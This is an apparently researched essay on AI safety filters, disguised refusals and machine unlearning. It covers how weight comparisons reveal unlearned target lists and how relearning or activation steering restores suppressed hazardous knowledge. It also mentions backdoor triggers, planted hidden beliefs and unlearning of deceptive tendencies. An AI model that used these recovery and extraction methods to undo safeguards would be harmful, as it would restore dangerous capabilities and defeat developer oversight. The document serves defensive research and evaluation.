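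*Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic's help page for people who use its chatbot, suggests avoiding patterns that trigger false alarms. This advice helps a chemistry teacher whose harmless question keeps getting blocked, but it also tells everyone else something about which questions the filters block. Handling such cases through individual appeals would reveal less to the public, but it would be slower and require staff who understand the subject.

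In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of answers and refusals from an AI system. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The explanations were about missing or conflicting information, so the result may not fully apply to safety refusals. Still, a developer whose classifier blocks too much would probably do better to reduce its mistakes than to write longer explanations.

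### Partial answers and false ones

Explicit refusals are easy to recognize, so a developer might prefer the model to give a partial answer, one with general information but no details that anyone could act on. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate responses to sensitive requests. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The motive people were assigned for asking, harmless or malicious, made almost no difference to how they felt about the response. The team also found that nine leading models rarely gave partial answers by default.

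Partial answers may also reveal less about a target list, because a simple count of refusals and answers misses them. *RefusalBench* found that half of the 18 frontier models it compared sometimes hedged but still helped with the most sensitive prompts.

Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that is deliberately vague or incomplete, seems cooperative, and doesn't say that the model is holding anything back. So the participants may have liked these answers partly because they didn't realize they were getting less than they had asked for. A biologist who received one could easily conclude that nothing more was known. The study didn't test partial answers in which the model said it was withholding something, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain with that disclosure.

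False answers would conceal even more, and users might not object at first. In an experiment on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance, Nahar and colleagues included deliberately false answers. People rated these as less accurate than true answers but were more satisfied with them than with refusals. A company that judged its safeguards by user ratings could therefore conclude that false answers were better than refusals. Nahar and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people accepted a system's invented answer more than half the time.

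Giving false answers instead of refusing would mostly harm people who are not attackers. In the example with 10,000 topics, the model would mislead people about some 200 harmless subjects to disguise 19 hazardous ones. A medical student who is refused an answer about physiology can look it up in a textbook, but one who gets a confident false answer has no reason to check. The student may then repeat the error in an exam or, later, in treating a patient. Once users know that some of a model's answers are deliberately false, they also have reason to doubt its correct ones, including those on safety.

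Disguised answers would also defeat the outside testing that many people want. Researchers found that Fable 5 refused ordinary medical questions, and they could do so only because the refusals were visible. If the model had given subtly wrong answers instead, the researchers would probably have recorded them as ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic would have had less reason to fix the classifier. The company's hidden safeguard on language model development soon became known.

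A developer can get some of the benefit without deceiving anyone. A model could explain in general terms how bees respond to a new queen and add that it does not give instructions on this subject. This would reveal a little more than a disguised answer, because the user would know that something was missing. But if the developer has already announced that it restricts beekeeping, most of what the admission reveals is already public, and the user knows to look elsewhere.

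## What a model's weights reveal, alone or compared with an earlier version

Anyone who has a model's weights can measure how it reacts internally to a question, as well as read its answers. They can do this as often as they like, and no company can watch for suspicious patterns or cut them off. In published experiments, the weights revealed far more about a forgotten question than the model's answers did, and having an earlier version as well revealed even more. But nearly all of these experiments used small forget sets, so it is hard to say how well the results apply to a model that has unlearned a large part of biology.

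### Why a targeted change leaves a trace

Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of activations, $a$, by a table of weights, $W$. Suppose a developer trains one such layer on a single text, whose activations are $v$. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that every training step then changes the table by some column of numbers multiplied by $v$. Since $v$ is the same each time, the steps add up to

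$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = u\,v^{\top}$$

where the column $u$ depends on what the developer was training the layer to do. For another text with activations $a$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta W\,a = u\,(v \cdot a)$$

The product $v \cdot a$ is large when the new text produces activations like those of the training text, and zero when the activations have nothing in common. The change in the weights therefore contains information about the text that caused it. If that text was about introducing a queen bee, the layer will behave differently on other beekeeping texts but much as before on a soup recipe.

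Real unlearning uses more than one text and changes many layers, so $\Delta W$ is a sum of many such pieces. When the texts share a subject, many of the pieces are similar and add up. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the largest components of the change tend to correspond to the subject of the training. The retain term probably makes this clearer, because it limits changes to the model's behavior on everything else.

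Auditors want to read these traces because developers who publish a model's weights often don't publish its training data. By July 2025, people could download more than 3,000 modified versions of Llama-2 7B. Someone could have trained one of them to drop its safeguards whenever a secret phrase appears, and an auditor who only asks the model questions would have to guess the phrase. Reading the change from the weights would avoid the guessing, and could also help check whether a company carried out a request to unlearn something. But any method that helps an auditor find out what changed will also help someone looking for the target list.

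### Finding one forgotten question

The FUMA experiments in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model reveals without an earlier version for comparison. The team made 258 unlearned models, all based on Llama-2 7B. In the main test, which used 101 of them, the observer had the model's weights and five questions without their answers, and knew that the model had unlearned exactly one of the five.

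| What the observer used | Right question picked |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% |
| Text of the model's answers | 22.5% |
| Size of the model's error on each question | 19.8% |
| Slope of the error, averaged over the model | 40.5% |
| Slope in the changed part, relative to the rest | 99.0% |

The slope is how much the error on a question would change if the weights changed slightly. Unlearning pushes the error up on one question while the retain term holds it down on similar ones, which leaves a narrow bump with steep sides. The steepness of the bump is a better clue than its height, because the model may make even larger errors on questions it never knew how to answer. When the researchers measured how sharply the error curved around each question, the targeted questions looked no different from others before unlearning but stood out afterward.

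The 99% figure depends on knowing which weights contain the change. To save computing power, the team left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Using the original weights alone, they identified the right question 33% of the time, which is still better than chance. When a developer changes the whole model, an observer has no separate set of added weights to examine. Mou and colleagues expect their results to carry over to this case because the size of the adapter made no difference, but they did not test this.

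The method still worked well with more questions to choose from, with a success rate of 98% for 1,000 candidates. In a harder test, the observer had only a general idea of which subjects the model might have unlearned, and 2,878 candidates. The method ranked the right question first for 27 of 30 models. Picking one question out of 2,878 takes about 11.5 bits of information, while each query to the model in the earlier example with 10,000 topics supplied only about 0.01 bits about the list, so access to the weights makes a large difference.

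However, all 2,878 questions came from the same dataset as the forgotten one. An outsider would have to write the candidates and might leave out the forgotten question. Every published test also included a forgotten question. If a list contains none, the method still ranks something first, and Mou and colleagues did not measure how often this would mislead an observer.

The method worked about equally well on models that had learned about invented authors shortly before unlearning them and on models that unlearned facts they already knew about real public figures. So the results don't seem to depend on the facts being newly learned, though a model may store new facts differently from those it picked up in its original training.

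The intensity of the unlearning probably matters more. The team trained each model to forget its one question for 600 passes, because models often still gave the original answer after fewer. Continuing to 1,000 passes made the forgotten question easier to pick out. Unlearning more questions on the same topic also helped, and going from one to twenty increased the right question's lead over the runner-up about twentyfold. Within this family of methods, more thorough removal is therefore easier to detect. Mou and colleagues suggest teaching the model plausible alternatives, so that it becomes uncertain instead of reliably wrong. They didn't test the idea, and such a model would mislead honest users as deliberately false answers do.

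### Comparing two versions

The same team found that an observer who saw only the unlearned model's errors picked the right question 20% of the time. When the observer could see how much the error on each question had risen since the earlier version, the figure was 49%. The earlier version shows which questions were already hard before unlearning.

Zhong and Raghunathan directly compare a model's weights with those of an earlier version. Their method, WeightWatch, finds the largest components of the change and measures how strongly each incoming query activates them. It records the range that ordinary conversations produce and flags any query that falls outside it. The method works without prior knowledge of what the model unlearned. The researchers tested it on three published models, each trained by others to forget or withhold a subject. To measure false alarms, they used ordinary conversations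 from which they had removed anything about that subject.

| Model | Subject | On-subject queries flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | 91.0% | 1.79% | 5% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | Biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B with circuit breaking | Harmful requests | 95.4% | 0.90% | 10% |

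The last column assumes that one query in a thousand concerns the removed subject. For the RMU model, the share of flags that are right would be

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.3621}{0.001 \times 0.3621 + 0.999 \times 0.0074} \approx 0.047$$

or about 5%, for the same reason that most refusals in the earlier example were mistakes. The Harry Potter model does no better by this measure, although the method caught 91% of the relevant queries, because it also raised more than twice as many false alarms.

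False alarms should become rarer as the system sees more traffic. If ordinary queries arrive in random order, the $n$th query has a chance of $2/n$ of setting a new high or low on any one component. With $t$ components, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For 1,000 components and a million queries, that is 0.2%. But the recorded range is also wider by then, so a query on the removed subject has to be more unusual to fall outside it. More traffic would make a flag more likely to be right, but it could also mean catching fewer of the queries on that subject.

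To find out what each model had unlearned, Zhong and Raghunathan also ran about 50,000 everyday conversations through it and looked only at those with the most extreme readings. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. For the other two, they included conversations in which the model had produced nonsense when asked about a removed subject. This audit revealed unlearned subjects even in the RMU model, where individual flags are very unreliable, because recognizing a common theme in a few dozen conversations takes much less accuracy than judging each query correctly.

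But the audit can only find subjects that come up in the sample. Harry Potter comes up fairly often in everyday conversations, but the most sensitive questions in virology probably almost never do. An auditor might therefore see that a model had unlearned something in biology but not know which questions its developer cared about.

The method also normally requires the earlier version. Without it, the researchers' detection was perfect on some models and close to guessing on others. They say that someone who knew about the technique could evade it. With both versions, they could also recover some of the removed knowledge, which raises the separate question of whether unlearning removes anything at all.

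### What auditors can read from other kinds of training

Most research comparing versions of a model has studied models that learned something new, but it shows how much detail a comparison can recover. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's activations with those of its original on random web text unrelated to the subject. The differences were enough to make the cake model bring up baking in conversations about other things. An AI agent that saw such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

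The traces mostly disappeared when the training data also contained enough unrelated text. Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted to one idea that every training example shared, and warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with more varied training. This matters for unlearning research because most test models there have unlearned a handful of similar items.

However, mixing in other text may hide less than this suggests. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared how two versions of a model scored possible next words and looked for words that the later version consistently favored. They still found relevant words when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the subject. In another test, one pass of the method turned up words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs planted in a model that had been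 further trained to hide them. In an earlier contest based on the same beliefs, some teams of human auditors failed after tens of hours of work.

One of the words was "chocolate". It came from a planted belief that AI systems that grade answers prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Someone who saw only the word would know to investigate chocolate but could hardly guess the belief. For hazardous knowledge, a comparison like this might reveal the name of a field or technique, but the person making it would still have to work out the actual question.

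Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, got a fuller answer by training models to describe their own changes in plain language. They gave each test model a favorite topic that it mentioned only when a secret code appeared. On a five-point scale for naming the topic, their method scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly. The method could also summarize news stories that a model had learned, but this required separate training, and a system trained for one task was essentially useless for the other. Reading a target list this way would first require thousands of similar models whose lists were already known.

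None of these three projects tested unlearning. Training a model to bring up cakes makes it more likely to use particular words, and a comparison with its earlier version can detect those words even in unrelated text. Unlearning mostly reduces what a model can do on a subject, and that change might not show up until someone raises the subject.

### Exact unlearning with an earlier version at hand

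Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that exact unlearning can expose removed data to someone who has both the old and new models. Exact unlearning should be the safest kind, since the new model has never seen that data, and it does seem safe when someone has only the new model. But both models predict ordinary English about equally well, so much of the difference between their predictions comes from the removed texts. A person who already has part of a removed text can use this difference to help work out the rest.

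The researchers trained two models on sentences from harmless biology papers, then retrained them without a tenth of the sentences. They assumed the observer knew the first half of each removed sentence and had either both versions' weights or both versions' word probabilities. The table shows how often the observer recovered the second half word for word.

| Access | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
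| Retrained version only | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Earlier version only | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Both versions | 19.2% | 7.5% |

The collection held about 5,300 sentences, so the observer would have had about 530 to complete. Having both versions raised the number of exact completions from about 37 to 102 for Phi-1.5, and from about 27 to 40 for Llama-2. Retraining therefore made the removed sentences easier to extract for anyone who had kept the old model, although most were still not completed exactly.

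Wu and colleagues invented 1,000 patient records and assumed that the observer knew a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The observer could recover 14% of the records exactly with the earlier version alone, 21% with both versions, and none with the retrained version alone. A hospital that honored a patient's request for deletion could thus expose the patient further if someone had saved a copy of the earlier model.

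Having both versions helped most when the earlier one had memorized the texts moderately well. If it had memorized them thoroughly, an observer could extract them from it without much help. The researchers also tried two defenses. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated text during retraining reduced the leak only slightly. Adding enough random noise to the training largely removed the extra leak, but left the model barely better at its task than one not trained for it.

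The biology sentences came from a part of the WMDP collection that represents general knowledge a model should keep. The "recovery on WMDP data" therefore involved no hazardous text, nor even the proxy knowledge that WMDP's questions test. "Exact" applies only to the final stage of training, which the researchers repeated without the removed sentences. Both models started from the same publicly available model, which had already had its general training. Retraining from scratch would cost far more, and this experiment doesn't show whether the leak would then be the same size.

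### Reconstructing text from nothing

*TRACE* (2026) removes the serious restriction of having to know half of each sentence. It assumes that the observer has the weights of both versions but none of the removed text. In the main tests, the researchers first trained models on invented question-and-answer pairs or sentences from news articles, then made them unlearn eight pairs or sentences at a time. They used six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

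With Llama-2 7B, they reconstructed 92% to 96% of the removed news sentences word for word, depending on the unlearning method. The figure was about 74% when 128 sentences were removed instead of eight. Larger models generally leaked more than the smallest ones, apparently because they had memorized the sentences better. These figures count the original sentences that appeared among the reconstructions but ignore wrong reconstructions, so an observer would still have to work out which sentences were real.

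Most of this success came from comparing the two versions. When the researchers ranked possible sentences by the earlier model's predictions alone, they recovered only 14% to 38%. The earlier model had memorized many other sentences too, and comparing it with the later version showed which ones someone had wanted to remove.

The WMDP test used longer passages, of up to 512 tokens, and measured how much of the original wording appeared in the right order. The method of Wu and colleagues was given the first ten words and *TRACE* was given no starting text, yet *TRACE* recovered more than twice as much of the wording on Llama-2 7B. The passages again came from the harmless biology papers that WMDP provides as knowledge to keep. A comparison can therefore reveal long scientific passages, but this result is not evidence that anyone has recovered hazardous ones.

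*TRACE* also excludes unlearning methods that suppress knowledge rather than trying to remove it. This matters more in research on hazardous knowledge than in research on privacy. Ren and colleagues classify RMU, the standard baseline for hazardous knowledge, as suppression, so the headline results don't cover it. They do cover NPO, which researchers use for both hazardous knowledge and privacy.

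Exact retraining revealed much less of the removed text. In a test with news sentences and a small model, *TRACE* recovered 51% of the sentences after NPO and 5% after retraining without them. This fits the findings of Wu and colleagues, whose observer started with half of every sentence. Retraining still leaves a difference between the versions, but it is much fainter, and someone with no text to start from can do little with it.

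Simpler defenses mostly did not work well. Compressing the unlearned model to 4 bits per weight left the recovery rate at 95%. Adding random noise reduced the leak but also weakened the unlearning, and further training on other text only partly reduced the leak.

### From memorized sentences to a field of science

A sentence can be reconstructed only if the model first memorized it. *TRACE* showed how much reconstruction depends on memorization by varying how many times a small model was trained on the news sentences before unlearning them. It also tested an observer who could see the model's word probabilities from before and after unlearning, but not its weights.

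| Passes through the text | Recovered with weights | Recovered with word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 | 76% | 55% |
| 6 | 84% | 58% |

Mou and colleagues note that attempts to tell whether a given text was in a large model's training data usually fail because the model is trained on most texts only a few times, among trillions of other words. They argue that unlearning creates unusually favorable conditions for such an attempt, since it trains the model many times on a few examples. A developer who removes a broad subject would use many more texts and repeat each one fewer times.

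A model also doesn't store its knowledge of a field as one set of sentences. Beekeepers have described how to introduce a queen in thousands of ways, and a model can know how to do it without being able to recite any of those descriptions. So how much exact text an observer can recover isn't a good measure of what they could learn about hazardous knowledge. They could find out that the developer had removed everything about queens without reconstructing any sentences.

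The experiments suggest that as the forget set grows, the subject of the removed material gets easier to identify but the individual texts get harder to recover. In FUMA, unlearning twenty questions on one topic made the target stand out more, and the subjects found in Zhong and Raghunathan's audits came from entire books or fields. But *TRACE* recovered a smaller share of the sentences when the model had unlearned 128 of them instead of eight. If a developer removes a large part of biology, anyone with both versions of the model will probably be able to tell that it was biology, and perhaps which parts. There is much less evidence that they could reconstruct the documents.

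The published results are more worrying for a short list of specific items. If a developer used one of the tested methods to remove a few dozen passages that the model had memorized, *TRACE* suggests that someone with both versions of the model could recover many of them. A short list also reveals the most about which items the specialists judged decisive. Removing only a few such items does less damage to ordinary science than removing a whole field, but it may leave a clearer record of what they were.

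It is also unclear whether the unlearning results apply to larger models. The largest model in any of the tests had 13 billion weights. The best current models are probably far larger, and nobody has published a comparable test on one of them. Bigger models memorize more, which would help an observer, but they also learn from much more varied data.

### Guarding earlier versions

Companies have good reason to keep old versions of their models, since they may need to undo a faulty update, investigate a complaint or show an auditor what changed. *TRACE* points out that this gives engineers, platform operators and auditors access to both old and new versions, often legitimately. It recommends exposing as few versions as possible, strictly controlling who can access them and combining unlearning with other privacy protections before release.

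The earlier version needs strict protection even if nobody compares it with the later one, because it can still answer hazardous questions. A company that locks away its unrestricted model for this reason has already done most of what the privacy researchers advise. It would also need to consider partial copies of the model, such as stored word probabilities, that become useful in a comparison. Wu and colleagues note that a customer could have saved these before the unlearning, when they seemed to be ordinary output. They want developers to judge an unlearning method by what it reveals to someone who has the model's earlier states, as well as by the final model.

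None of this helps once the earlier weights are public. People routinely save copies of open-weight models, so a developer who later publishes an unlearned version gives them two versions to compare. The comparison may reveal which part of the old model to look at, even if the developer was trying to correct a mistake. The developer may still want to publish the safer model, since most new users will download it, but should not expect the change to go unnoticed. Unlearning before the first release avoids the problem if the original stays private.

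Researchers often publish both the original model and the unlearned version so that others can check their work. Zhong and Raghunathan could test the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version because both are available. Publishing both does little harm and has considerable scientific benefit when the unlearned knowledge is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It would be reckless if the model had unlearned real weapons knowledge, and a team with such a model could instead let approved researchers run tests on its own computers.

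Li and colleagues proposed giving trusted users the original version of an unlearned public model. If the public model were open-weight and an approved laboratory received the original's weights, the laboratory could compare the weights from before and after unlearning. The company could prevent this by offering the original only through its own service, as long as the service returned only text. Anthropic's arrangement avoids the problem because Fable and Mythos have the same weights.

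## Whether unlearned models still hold the knowledge: the evidence from relearning

Comparing an unlearned model with an earlier version requires access to both. Someone who has only the unlearned model can still train it further to see whether the removed knowledge comes back, which researchers call relearning. In most published tests, much of it does, but researchers disagree about why. The extra training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model that knowledge again.

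This matters for safety because if hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, training on texts that don't contain it may be enough to bring it back. A person who wants to teach a model hazardous knowledge it lacks must already have texts that contain it, and could read them without using the model.

Many early tests could not show whether unlearning had removed knowledge or only hidden it. Researchers trained an unlearned model on part of the forget set and counted the steps until its scores recovered. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) pointed out that nobody knows how many steps would indicate that the knowledge was hidden rather than gone. They proposed training the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others.

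### Training on some facts and testing on others

Suppose a model has learned when each of 100 shops opened in the invented town of Pellworth, and its developer unlearns all 100 dates. An outsider then trains the model on the correct years for 80 of the shops and tests it on the other 20, offering four possible years for each. Knowing when the 80 shops opened doesn't help anyone work out when the other 20 did, so a model that has lost the dates should get about 25% right, however well it learns the 80. If it gets 80% right, the dates must still have been in its weights.

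This works only if the facts are independent. If every shop on Mill Street opened in the year the street was built, a model could infer some of the other 20 dates from the 80 it was trained on. A researcher can check for this by giving the same training to a model that has never been trained on anything about Pellworth. If that model also does well on the 20, the test can't show whether the unlearned model still held the knowledge.

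Deeb and Roger define removal in a similar way. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the bakery had opened in a different year, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this directly for a real language model, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

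The researchers applied the test to Llama 3 8B with four sets of questions. Three covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of historical events, general exam subjects, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. The fourth covered random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers taught the model before unlearning them. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same training, not far above guessing.

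### What the 88% figure means

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same extra training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model}}$$

For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. The figure is slightly less dramatic than it sounds because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of $25/70 \approx 36\%$. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%, so the share of knowledge beyond chance that came back would be

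$$\frac{61.6 - 25}{70 - 25} \approx 0.81$$

or about 81%, which is still most of it.

Even when the team applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, the extra training brought most of the dates back.

The birthdays were an exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are easier to remove, and they warn that tests based on such facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. They tried only one set of this kind, but the warning also applies to the many studies that use TOFU, because models learn its invented authors late in training too.

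The team also checked that its test could detect well-hidden facts. It built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays but gave the right answer only 35% of the time. Training on some of the birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a method hid each of Pellworth's dates in a different way, training on 80 of them might not recover the bakery's date, even though the model still held it. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

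### Recovery from ten unrelated examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used training examples from outside the forget set. They had the weights of three versions of Zephyr-7B: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. The team scored the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model could not score badly just by refusing.

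| Safeguard | Before further training | After ten examples | Share of the drop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten examples that exclude the tested knowledge can hardly teach a model to answer more than a thousand biology questions, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. RMU did worse than refusal training, which doesn't try to remove anything. NPO did best, but the model had also lost six points of general knowledge, so wider damage may be why some of the knowledge didn't return.

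The team also restored the RMU model's score to 64.7% without any training, by changing its activations while it ran. Since the weights stayed the same, the model could not have learned the answers this way. The linear probes Li and colleagues had used on RMU were evidently too weak to find knowledge still in the model.

### Suppression and removal

In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's test, this distinction made no visible difference for knowledge learned in the original training, since the method based on gradient ascent also failed to remove it. Ren and colleagues also note growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression.

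In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) looked inside unlearned models for signs that the knowledge had survived. In one test, they made Yi-6B unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. With two of the unlearning methods, brief retraining on the same texts brought accuracy on them back to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. This alone doesn't show that the knowledge had survived, because the model could have learned it again from the texts. But the model's activations had hardly changed even before the retraining. On a scale where 1 means that two models represent a set of texts in the same way, the original and unlearned versions scored nearly 1 in every layer.

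This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of a model's activity when it processes text about the Pellworth bakery relates to English, shops and dates in general. The model could lose the bakery's opening year and its activity would still be almost the same.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model's scores after unlearning can be a poor guide to what it has lost. In the table, the two versions unlearned with repeated gradient ascent score equally badly until the researchers retrain them on the forget set, when a difference appears. The researchers used unrelated data instead to retrain the version unlearned with the selective method, which changes only the most influential weights.

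| Yi-6B version | Forget set, before → after relearning | Other data, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate gradient ascent | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Aggressive gradient ascent | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Selective method | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the other data. The selective method comes closest to what a developer wants, and the researchers call its result "seemingly irreversible", but it lowered the model's score by 14 points on data it was supposed to retain. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and the researchers did not run that test on the selectively unlearned model.

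### Why the knowledge comes back

A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes one explanation for why so little training is enough to undo unlearning. NPO leaves the model in a narrow dip, where its loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change even slightly, so a little further training moves them out of the dip. This doesn't explain why the right answers return rather than new wrong ones.

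Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" either by losing that fact or by losing its grasp of what a capital is. When they unlearned "The capital of France is Paris", the effect on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% as strong. Much of the damage from unlearning is therefore to general ideas, and training on other texts that use those ideas can repair it. In the Pellworth example, the model might lose its ability to give opening dates for shops while the bakery's date stays in the weights.

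Their experiments fit this explanation. In 50 unlearning runs, they noted when the model's error on ordinary data had risen by 0.1%. Relearning usually reversed the forgetting after that point, but not the forgetting before it.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, turned a similar idea into a formula. A model's activations on a set of texts vary along many directions, called components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and reflect what the texts have in common, while the many minor ones carry details of particular texts. The team found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. In theory, the share of the change in component $k$ that $T$ steps of further training reverse is roughly

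$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance and $c$ is a constant. If a training run reverses 95% of the change in a dominant component, it reverses only about 3% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. A run ten times as long would reverse about 26%. The formula relies on a simplified, linear picture of the model, but it shows why a change to minor components could last longer.

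In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) directly measured the overlap between the changes made by unlearning and relearning. The fifty largest components they analyzed accounted for 34% of the changes from relearning and 33% to 41% of those from the older unlearning methods. Many of these components corresponded to broad terms for the subject or to common words such as "the" and "in".

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) look at individual weights instead. They argue that an unlearning method should change the weights that matter for the forget set but not for ordinary text, because training on ordinary text barely changes those weights. Earlier researchers had suggested that unlearning lasts longer when it moves the weights further from their original values, but the team objects that random damage also moves them far. Across 30 unlearned models, a score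 based on the team's idea had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance (−1 would be a perfect prediction). This is compatible with the explanation based on components, since in both, unlearning fails when it changes what hazardous texts share with harmless ones.

### How much the newest methods add

Several new methods try to avoid the shared components. CIR, from Sondej and Yang, filters them out of each change to the weights. MCU, from Xiao and colleagues, removes them from the loss that drives unlearning. Xiao and colleagues applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on 80% of the unlearned facts and asked it about the rest. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

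| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after relearning | Biology, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

This is a large improvement. In biology, accuracy after the combined method stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge fell by less than a point. A different team confirmed that CIR resists relearning.

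The comparison somewhat overstates the new methods' advantage. RMU lowered this model's general-knowledge score by 12 to 20 points, but usually by only one or two in Li and colleagues' experiments, so this may not be RMU at its best. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR cut the points regained from 17.0 to 5.7, but half of that improvement comes from a higher starting score. The tests are also small. Sondej and Yang kept only 144 biology questions after filtering, and Xiao and colleagues filtered theirs in the same way and tested on a fifth of what remained. If their filtering left a similar number, each test question would be worth more than three points.

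Sondej, Yang and Mahdi report that RepSelect, their successor to CIR, reduced the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as older methods did, measured after relearning. It worked on three models, for both facts and unwanted tendencies, and lowered general knowledge scores by no more than 2%. The ratios are large partly because the older methods had so little effect. Every method had to stop once it had disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and in the biology test on Llama, only RepSelect had achieved much unlearning by then.

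Two papers from November 2026 also report progress. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model unlearned with NPO answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after training on 60 examples from the forget set, but only 36% with the paper's added protection. Training on those examples may have taught the model some of this knowledge anew rather than recovered it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by including a model trained without the forget set for comparison. After relearning, the model unlearned with the paper's version of NPO reproduced hardly more of the removed text than the comparison model did.

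Some unlearned models appear to resist relearning because unlearning damaged their general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little because they no longer worked properly on anything, while a model unlearned with RMU, which left it usable, regained about 27 points. In *SAUL* (2026), a model unlearned with a method designed to resist relearning scored 41% on general knowledge, compared with about 54% for models that had forgotten just as much through other methods.

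Resistance to relearning can also drop suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tried to remove a tendency to deceive. One model gave deceptive answers about 4% of the time after relearning on ten examples, and about 84% of the time after 25. A second model's rate after 25 examples was about 24%. Testing with only ten examples would have made the unlearning look successful in both models.

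Other teams will need to test the newest results before anyone can rely on them. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, an earlier method designed to withstand further training, and after trying a wider range of training settings they recovered as much as they got by training the original model. Encouragingly, Sondej and colleagues did test RepSelect against an attacker who knew how it worked, and they found no extra weakness.

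### What a leaked list adds

A target list and suppressed knowledge are more dangerous together. Someone with only the list must find the answers elsewhere, while a novice with only the model may be able to restore its knowledge but wouldn't know which of thousands of possible questions to ask.

A leak that includes the forget set can also help restore the removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test resembles a partial leak of the forget set, since the person training the model has four-fifths of the unlearned facts and recovers most of the rest. Xu and colleagues found that knowledge returned fastest with training on the forget set and more slowly with other data.

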